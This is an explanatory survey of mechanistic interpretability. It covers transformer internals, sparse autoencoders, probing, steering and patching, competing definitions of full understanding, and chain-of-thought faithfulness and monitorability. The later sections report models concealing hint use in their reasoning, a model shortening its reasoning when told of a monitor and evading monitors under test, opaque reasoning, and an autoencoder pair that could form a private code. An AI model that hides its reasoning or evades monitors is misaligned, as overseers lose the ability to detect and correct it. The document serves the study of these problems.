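# Full understanding of neural network computation: what it would require and how interpretability success could be measured

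## What is inside a trained network and how researchers examine it

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplication and addition, whose results depend on the input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the structure of these operations and the training data. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces.

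Anyone who has a copy of a model can print every weight and record every intermediate result while the model answers a question. For a large model, this yields billions of numbers but no explanation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

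Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to work out the network's procedure from those intermediate results. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from the machine instructions of a compiled program.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, perhaps five in this case. For each token, it looks up a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, in a table of weights. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model then keeps one such list for every position in the text and changes it step by step.

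An activation is any number or list of numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt. Activations differ between "France" and "Italy", while the weights stay the same for every prompt.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, combines their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the current position's list. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix to produce a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to every entry (a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the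 original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons.

Both parts add to the running list and never overwrite it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its content after the last layer is

final list = embedding + the sum, over all layers, of (attention output + MLP output).

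Researchers can split the sum into its contributions and examine them one at a time. This helps a great deal, though less than it seems to, because each contribution depends on everything that earlier layers added.

At the end, the model multiplies the list at the last position by one more table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest probability.

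Some of what happened in between follows from the design alone. The last position started out as the embedding of "is", which has nothing to do with France. Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must have carried something about France to the end of the prompt. With no layers, the model could predict only from the current token, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The design does not determine how the model gets from "France" to "Paris", so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied such capital-city tasks in models from 124 million to 176 billion weights. They found that a key part of the mechanism, though not all of it, was a simple addition to the running list, usually made by an MLP.

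### From neurons to features

The first wave of this research, from about 2014 to 2020, examined image classifiers one neuron at a time. Some neurons had an obvious meaning. Amodei gives the example of a neuron that detects cars, which draws on neurons that detect wheels and is active when the wheels are in the lower part of the picture. In the field's standard terms, "wheel" is a feature, a property of the input or of the model's state that a neuron or some other pattern of activations represents. The wheel detectors, the car detector and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. In 2020 Chris Olah, who led much of this work, and his colleagues asked what would happen if people were willing to "spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections" (quoted in The Transmitter's *Trading places*).

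Researchers turned to language models around 2021 and soon found circuits there too. The best known circuit continues repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to match the second B to the position of C, and raises the score of C as the next token. Barez and colleagues report that this account is accurate for a small two-layer model without MLPs, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

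Single neurons proved hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats and tokens of programming code. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

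Researchers therefore began to look for features in directions rather than in single neurons. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a feature may correspond to a direction in that space that involves many neurons. In a classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

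### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for this mixing is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a network small enough to check. They trained it to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles, but when they were rarely present, it stored all five.

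The five features can be drawn as arrows of length one, evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Projecting the stored point onto an arrow gives the reading for that feature. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, the readings for the features on either side are 0.31, and those for the two farther ones are −0.81. A cut-off that sets negative and small positive readings to zero removes all the false ones, though it also shrinks the true one a little. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62. No cut-off can fix this interference, because the absent feature has a higher reading than the two present ones, so the scheme is useful only if such combinations are rare.

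It is not established whether large language models do the same thing. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that features at right angles, with no overlap, also produce polysemantic neurons if they are all rotated together away from the neurons' own axes.

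The hypothesis has shaped the tools all the same. If features lie along overlapping directions, somebody has to find those directions, and the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the amount of each, mostly zero. Training in the standard version minimises

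‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the amounts in z, which penalizes the SAE for every item it uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers or another model then label an item by looking at the texts on which it is most active. According to Amodei, one item stands for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a single mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

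### Reading activations and changing them

A label of this kind is a guess about what correlates with an activation, and so is the result of a probe, one of the most widely used tools in the field. To find out whether a model registers parts of speech, for example, a researcher records the activations at one layer for many words, marks each word's part of speech, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new words, the layer contains information about part of speech or about something that correlates with it, such as word frequency. A powerful enough probe can also learn arbitrary labels, so Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers also train the same probe on random labels and count only the difference in accuracy.

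Even a clean result doesn't show that the network uses the information, which may be left over from an earlier step and ignored by later layers. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, gives a medical analogy. The drug L-DOPA eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve, but treating the headaches wouldn't affect the improvement because they don't cause it. The link between the two is only correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, which is unusually easy in a neural network because they can overwrite any activation in the middle of a run.

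Steering is the simplest way to intervene on a model's activations. To find a direction for refusal, researchers average the activations over requests the model refuses and over matched requests it answers, then subtract the second average from the first. They then add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs on a new prompt. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that intervening along this direction strongly changed how often models refused. Anthropic did something similar as a public demonstration with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because the feature for the bridge had been amplified.

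In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then measure what the model can no longer do. Ablating the induction heads in small models makes the models worse at picking up patterns from the prompt, which is good evidence that those heads matter for this ability.

With activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, the question can be much narrower. Sharkey and colleagues use the capitals again. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save the activations. Then run it on "The capital of France is", but at one chosen head and position put in the saved value from the Italian run. The measure is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and the effect of the patch is

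effect = margin in the normal run − margin in the patched run.

If the margin is 5 in the normal run and −2 in the patched one, the effect is 7 and the model now prefers "Rome". That head at that position evidently carries much of the difference between the two countries. An effect of zero suggests that the patched location does not matter for this contrast. It may still matter for other things. Both prompts call for a city, so the experiment cannot detect the parts of the model that determine that the answer should be a city. Patching is also slow because each component needs a separate run. Researchers often use a faster approximation based on derivatives, which covers every connection at once but can be wrong where the network is strongly nonlinear.

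Causal evidence is better than correlational evidence, but it can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing because another part of the network does the same job. A steering direction may move several features at once, and its success does not show that the model has no other representation of refusal. The Transmitter describes cases in which an intervention tied a function to the wrong part of a network, and others in which researchers changed a behaviour by editing weights outside the part their search had identified. Shi and colleagues deal with this by grading claims about a feature on a scale. The lowest claim is that the feature is present in the activations, which a probe can support. The highest is an explanation of the network's computation, which needs interventions and measured changes in behaviour. Much confusion in the field comes from using evidence near the bottom of the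 scale to support claims near the top.

### Testing from outside and from inside

All the methods above are white-box, meaning they require access to the weights and activations, which outsiders often lack. Black-box methods, such as benchmarks and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour), use only inputs and outputs. They are fast and inexpensive enough to cover many cases, and they are sufficient for many purposes.

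In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe three limits of black-box tests. Two models can give the same answers on every test even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Concerns like this last one motivated Anthropic's goal, announced in 2025, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Barez and colleagues also warn that it is largely untested whether understanding a model helps make it safer, so the failings of black-box tests are not enough to justify looking inside.

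With these tools, a researcher can label a million features and confirm a dozen circuits by patching, and still not know how much of the model remains unexplained. It is still unclear what a complete account of a network's computation would be, and how researchers would know they were close to one.

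## What "full understanding" could mean

Researchers who want to fully understand neural networks disagree about what that would involve. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) but concedes that nobody has a watertight definition of it. He adds that a field can progress for a while without one, as AI capabilities advanced quickly even though general intelligence is hard to define. Still, the proposed definitions differ so much that the same network could count as fully understood under one and barely understood under another.

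### Having the weights

On the simplest definition, someone fully understands a network if they have a complete and exact description of it. Anyone with a copy of the weights meets this standard, but *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that nobody can say how an image classifier tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised the same problem for neuroscientists. If they studied an artificial network, they would know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and every training example, but would still have to work out what it meant to understand the network.

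With the right analysis, a complete description of a system might be enough to understand it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502 from the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the simulation as if it were a brain.

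The researchers removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered to only one or two games. It would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specific to that game, because each transistor helps carry out a simple function, such as addition, that a game happens to need. The switching of some transistors also closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew that these transistors had no direct part in setting it. Reducing all the activity to six components identified the chip's real clock and read-write signals, but knowing about them does little to explain how the chip runs a program.

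Engineering students learn a much better account of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on other modules, such as the arithmetic unit, which adds the contents of two registers and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Someone who knows this can name every module, say how its outputs depend on its inputs and find it on the silicon. They can usually ignore individual transistors.

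The study is a warning about methods, but it doesn't prove that they must fail on neural networks. The simulation only started up the games, which exercised a narrow range of the chip's states, and Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors might have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to that by writing prompts that isolate one behaviour. However, they can't assume that a readable account of the model exists. The 6502 had one because a small team designed it in modules, but nobody designed the internal organisation of a trained language model.

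### The missing level

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. These levels help describe what the weights leave out. The computational level is the problem the machine solves and why it solves it. The algorithmic level is the steps it takes and how it represents the data. The implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the steps. For the induction heads described earlier, the problem is to continue a repeated sequence, the algorithm is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, and the implementation is a particular pair of attention heads with particular weights.

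Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers know essentially everything about the implementation level of a neural network. They usually have some idea of the problem the network solves, since they chose the training objective, but they don't know the algorithm it uses.

A network's algorithm can't be inferred just from the level above, the task it performs. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, describe a small example that Jarvis and colleagues devised. Four points sit at the corners of a square, and opposite corners share a label, so no straight line separates the two classes. Each point also has a third coordinate, which separates the classes by a distance Δ. If Δ is large, a small network trained on the four points learns to use two neurons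 that read the third coordinate. If Δ is small, it learns to use four neurons, one for each point. Both solutions label all four points correctly, so finding out which one the network has learned requires looking at its individual neurons. A full account therefore needs all three levels and the connections between them. Whittington and Dorrell are hopeful that only a few low-level details matter for choosing between algorithms, but they say their thesis is far from substantiated.

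### A program that a person can read

Under a more demanding definition, a network is fully understood once somebody has written an equivalent program that a person can read. This fits a common view in neuroscience that explaining a system means identifying its parts, their organisation and their activities, and showing how these produce its behaviour. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, add that the description should be abstract but detailed enough to be "runnable". Lillicrap and Kording think a good intermediate language would let programmers write a strong Go player or image classifier directly, with no training, but in 2019 they knew of no such language.

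"Equivalent" needs care. In the four-point example, a program that reads the third coordinate gives the same answers as the four-neuron network on all four points and is still the wrong explanation of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same intermediate steps. If the explanation produces the values sᵢ at layer i and the model produces the activations xᵢ, the explanation is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that

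sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for every input in the set.

A copy of the network passes this test perfectly, which brings back the first definition. Requiring that a person can read the program rules out the copy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this requirement with compression, because a good explanation exploits regularities and so takes less space than the data it explains. Compression isn't sufficient either, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The program has to be exact, follow the same steps as the network and be organised for a human reader. It is an open question whether large models have such a program.

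### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short set of rules could capture image recognition or language. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and any short list omits many rules that together matter for playing well. They expect image recognition and language to resemble Go, because much of what a person knows is a collection of separate facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and one famous song is about red ones. No principle generates these facts, so any system that uses them has to store them.

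AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this to argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured what the model does, it would suggest that developers could have built a vastly smaller model in the first place. A looser description is possible, but it leaves out the unusual cases, which are often where a model is dangerous.

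The argument is strong against short, exact explanations, but understanding can also rest on long ones. People understand a microprocessor or French law with the help of reference works and one another. A long explanation can also be orderly. If a model answers questions about capitals by applying one general procedure to a large table of stored facts, a person can understand the procedure and consult the table. Lillicrap and Kording themselves recommend dividing a description into compact principles and incompressible data, although they draw the line between the learning rule and what the network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect some order inside the network too. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must have learned regularities, whereas one trained on randomised data can only memorise.

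Nobody has established how much of a large model is procedure and how much is lookup table. If most of its skill lies in millions of small exceptions that interact, as in Go, then a complete translation of the model into readable code would be too long for anyone to read, and the objection about unusual cases would apply in full to every shorter version.

### How it works and how it came to work that way

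If the trained network is too complicated to explain, one could explain the training instead. The code that defines and trains an image classifier can take fewer than 100 lines, and Lillicrap and Kording say that practitioners undeniably understand it. It also lets them build variants and predict some of the results. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the same strategy, in which researchers specify the architecture, the objective and the learning algorithm, and treat particular computations as consequences of these. It notes the drawback that the explanation must also include the training data, which for vision may mean all of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs.

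The recipe explains why a network of this kind became good at its task, but it can leave open what this particular network does. In the four-point example, changing Δ, which is part of the training data, changes the learned algorithm even though the code stays the same. Someone who knew both the code and the data would still have to work out the theory for that case, or train the network and inspect it, to find the algorithm.

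Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), a list of eight increasingly difficult goals for the field, distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge. Inspection transparency means understanding a model by examining it after training. Training process transparency means understanding when and why its features arose. Hubinger's example is the sudden change during transformer training when induction heads appear. He holds that the second kind depends on the first, because explaining how a mechanism developed requires being able to recognise it at some point. On this view, a full account includes the learning rule but also requires understanding the mechanisms it produces.

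Hubinger's list also separates two kinds of question about a trained model. He uses "best-case transparency" for the ability to answer questions about one piece of the model, such as "What does attention head X do?" Answering "Does X exist in the model anywhere?" requires worst-case transparency, because the question covers every piece. The first goal on the list is to understand most of the important pieces of most models. Only the fourth goal includes reliable answers to the second kind of question, and only for models that are not trying to evade inspection.

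### A person who can answer any question

Under a third definition, a network is fully understood when some person can answer any question about it. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, argued against this definition in a comment on Gao's essay.

1. The world is very detailed, and AI systems inherit much of that detail.
2. No person can hold all of it in mind, so nobody could answer arbitrary questions about such a system unaided.
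3. Suppose the person has plenty of time and needs to take in only the detail that bears on one question. A perfect answer still requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong.
4. That argument has to cover the whole model.
5. Covering the whole model requires all of its detail, which nobody can hold.

Shah concludes that full human understanding is unattainable, and that understanding on demand, which sounds more modest, is unattainable for the same reason.

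The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third depends on the question. If someone asks why a model answered "Paris" to one prompt, a researcher can run that prompt and measure how much everything outside the proposed explanation contributed. Anything that stays inactive on that prompt is irrelevant. But safety questions are usually about all inputs. If someone asks whether the model ever gives a false answer on purpose, no finite set of runs is enough, because a mechanism active only under rare conditions could overturn the answer. In Hubinger's terms, a claim about one piece becomes a claim about every piece when it must hold for all inputs.

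The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because researchers could cover a whole model without holding all of it in mind at once, just as an auditor can check a company's accounts one page at a time. Hubinger describes a similar route, in which researchers understand more and more pieces until they have the whole model, then check it for the property in question, though he doubts that this is the easiest way. This works only if the pieces don't change one another's meaning, and Hubinger warns that deception could lie in the interactions between parts that researchers understand individually. The roughly 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups. Researchers would have to show that most of these pairs don't interact, though that is probably true.

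So Shah's argument shows that perfect answers need some general reason for ruling out most interactions without examining them. No one has found such a reason for a large language model, though the argument does not prove that perfect answers are impossible. A mathematician who commented on the same essay raised the related possibility that researchers could find a good explanation for every small region of the possible inputs but none that holds for all of them.

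### Settling for most of it

Shah anticipates that people might settle for answers that are much more reliable than other methods provide. He used to be more optimistic about this weaker goal, but he now thinks it is hard in practice too, partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network make up for a part that researchers have removed. He also asks why anyone would still call this goal "ambitious".

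The amount of error that is acceptable matters more than the name. A natural measure is the share of a model's performance that remains when researchers replace the model, or a part of it, with their explanation. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from about late 2023, one participant objected that the small, old model GPT-2 already gets most of the way from very crude prediction to GPT-4's full performance, because so much of text prediction is basic grammar and common phrases. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90% might therefore cover none of the abilities that people worry about.

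Another participant replied that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being slightly better everywhere, so researchers could study those things directly. Some of the performance may also be lost because the replacement is crude and puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. This is a good answer when researchers know which ability they are worried about, but it helps less when they are searching for something nobody has thought of.

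In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq imagines destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 and in GPT-4. GPT-2's outputs may change a great deal, but GPT-4's may change much less, since the surviving 5% could be enough for most common predictions. If he is right, the same score reflects less understanding as models improve, and approximate understanding could seem to hold steady while the unexplained part grew. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision, and under a chosen measure of precision. Someone who wants only rough control over a model needs less precision than someone who wants a guarantee about it. Gao accepts imperfect measures as a way to make progress, but reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of.

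### Description at several levels

Another way to handle the problem of detail is to describe a system in layers. An engineer doesn't keep all 3,510 of the microprocessor's transistors in mind, and moves down a layer only when a question requires it. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by its individual molecules. AI Frontiers recommends that AI researchers also start at the top layer. It favours representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons, and reports that this work has made models more honest and harder to attack.

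Lillicrap and Kording had already explained why the comparison with a gas may mislead. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, so averages capture nearly everything that matters. The cells of a brain, however, may each be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. A trained network is like the brain because all of its training shapes each weight. A high-level description can still be useful for prediction and control, but it won't be a working model of the network wherever performance depends on details.

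Engineers design a chip so that its levels of description fit together. A logic gate gives the same output for the same inputs whichever part of the program is running, so someone reasoning about gates can safely ignore the voltages underneath. For a neural network, researchers would have to show that the details omitted at each level make no difference at the level above, which is the hidden-structure problem again. There are also levels above the model. A complete account of a language model ends with its probabilities for the next token, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that products built on such models add tools, repeated sampling and sometimes other models, whose combined behaviour needs its own explanation.

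### An explanation that only an algorithm can use

The difficulties with memory and reading speed come from assuming that a person must do the understanding. People may also be limited in which concepts they can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider "alien concepts", which a model uses in its computation but people could not understand however much they were taught. They call the contrary belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of what matters to such a system's behaviour. They regard the principle as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, but offer no argument that it is true.

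Under the fourth definition, a network is fully understood when there is a formal explanation of its behaviour from which an algorithm can derive answers to questions about it, even if no person could follow the explanation. Lillicrap and Kording mentioned a similar idea in 2019, when they wondered whether only superhuman systems might be able to understand trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has built a research programme on the bet that every regularity in a network's computation has a formal explanation of this kind.

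The weights pose a problem for this definition too, because they are a formal object that an algorithm can use by running the model. A formal explanation has to offer more, such as an answer that would take too much computation to get by running the model. Suppose a model does something harmful on one input in a trillion. Testers who tried random inputs would need about a trillion runs to see it once, while a good enough explanation might allow an algorithm to deduce the rate from the weights. That would meet Shah's demand to account for the whole model, but not his first definition, under which the person must do the work without delegating it to another system. Someone who relied on such an explanation would have to trust the algorithm, and might still be unable to say how the model gets from "France" to "Paris".

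## What written reasoning and translated activations reveal and omit

Nobody has a complete account of a large network, so researchers work with partial traces, which record some steps of a computation and omit others. One such trace is written reasoning, or chain of thought, the text that many language models generate as they work toward an answer. Researchers get other traces from tools that turn activations into words. Both kinds read like explanations, so people can easily trust them too much.

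### Needing the text and reporting the cause

A standard transformer generates one token per pass through its layers, adds it to the text and runs again. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to go through the text, but a shorter one can happen without appearing there.

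In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its activations suggested that it had already computed 491 while reading the question.

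Written reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that actually determined the answer. This is different from whether the model needed the text to reach the answer, and the two properties have different tests. To test for need, researchers delete, shorten or alter the reasoning and compare

P(answer | prompt, original reasoning) with P(answer | prompt, altered reasoning).

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers change something in the prompt, confirm that the answer changes with it, and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. If the answer is equally probable with and without the change, it did not depend on the change.

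A text can pass either test and fail the other. A model that has memorised 7 × 8 may write that it recalled the product from the multiplication table, which is accurate but unnecessary. Or suppose a prompt contains a note that the answer is C, and the model writes a long argument that ends in C, then copies its answer from the last line. Deleting the argument might well change the answer, so the text was necessary. But the argument never mentions the note that determined its conclusion.

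Sometimes a model's final answer does not match its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in its reasoning but answered 48. They had suspected that the model memorised wrong answers to such problems during training. In that case, the written calculation is correct but explains the output poorly.

### The 2025 hint experiments

The best known measurements of faithfulness come from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to a particular option. There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user mentioned that a professor favoured the option, and in another, the prompt included answer data that the model had supposedly obtained without authorisation. The researchers kept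 the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint had probably caused the switch, and calculated

disclosure rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges using the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option.

After correcting for answers that would have changed by chance, the study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the unauthorised data, the rates were 20% and 29%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

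These models are long out of date, and the experiment was a hard test because a model can pick up a hint to a multiple-choice question within a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. We can therefore infer little from the disclosure rates about tasks that are too long to do without text. But the results show that a detailed, orderly argument is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the answer.

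Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a newer example with the same structure. When they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) with a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt and appeared not to replicate through the public version of the model.

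### Monitorability in 2026

Developers now put much of their effort into monitorability, which is easier to achieve than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour by reading the written reasoning. The reasoning can leave out most causes of an answer and still be monitorable, as long as it includes the ones that reveal misbehaviour.

A measure of monitorability has to count false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything catches all misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers multiplied two rates:

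score = share of bad cases flagged × share of harmless cases left unflagged.

A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and leaves 80% of the harmless ones alone scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitorability fell sharply from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers non-adversarial tests, which leave the model's reasoning alone, and adversarial tests, in which testers try to get the model to evade the monitor. The card reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" for Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A gap at most lengths suggests that Astra's reasoning is less informative for its length, and not merely shorter.

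Gizmodo quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Forkast reports controllability, or how well a model can shape its written reasoning as instructed, at 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The higher figure is a problem for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning this way can also leave things out, though Forkast calls the change an improvement.

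OpenAI gives several reasons not to be alarmed. It found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The findings about evasion also come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

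The first of these reasons is the most important, but it depends on models still needing text for hard tasks, which may change. According to Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that adds internal computation people cannot easily read. If a model can pass a result through the same layers several times, it can take more steps before it has to write anything down, and so complete more tasks without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read. Anthropic also treats this as a safety question. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it assessed "opaque reasoning" alongside the ability to keep secrets.

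### Translating an activation into a paragraph

Researchers can look in the activations for any computation that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, turns one activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained to compress an activation and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is this text instead of a list of dictionary items.

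The system consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser writes a description of the activation. Its input is a fixed prompt for an explanation, with the activation inserted in place of one token's embedding. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activation. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step.

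The researchers could not train the pair from scratch, because a language model that receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word writes nonsense. They first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave the verbaliser a readable style, but it also meant that both models were initially trained on Opus 4.5's guesses.

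The main training stage uses no summaries. For an activation h, the verbaliser writes a description z, the reconstructor turns z into a new activation AR(z), and the verbaliser receives the reward

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖².

The verbaliser receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that score well, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The researchers also take the logarithm of the error and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

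They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summary stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

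The reward compares two lists of numbers and does not check whether the description is true. The two models could develop a private code, in which seemingly meaningless text encodes exactly what the reconstructor should produce. Something like this happened in early runs without the summary stage, when the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction score rose. The verbaliser could also copy the original input, and the reconstructor could work out the activation from that. The descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they cannot copy all of it because they are under 500 tokens long and the training inputs were longer.

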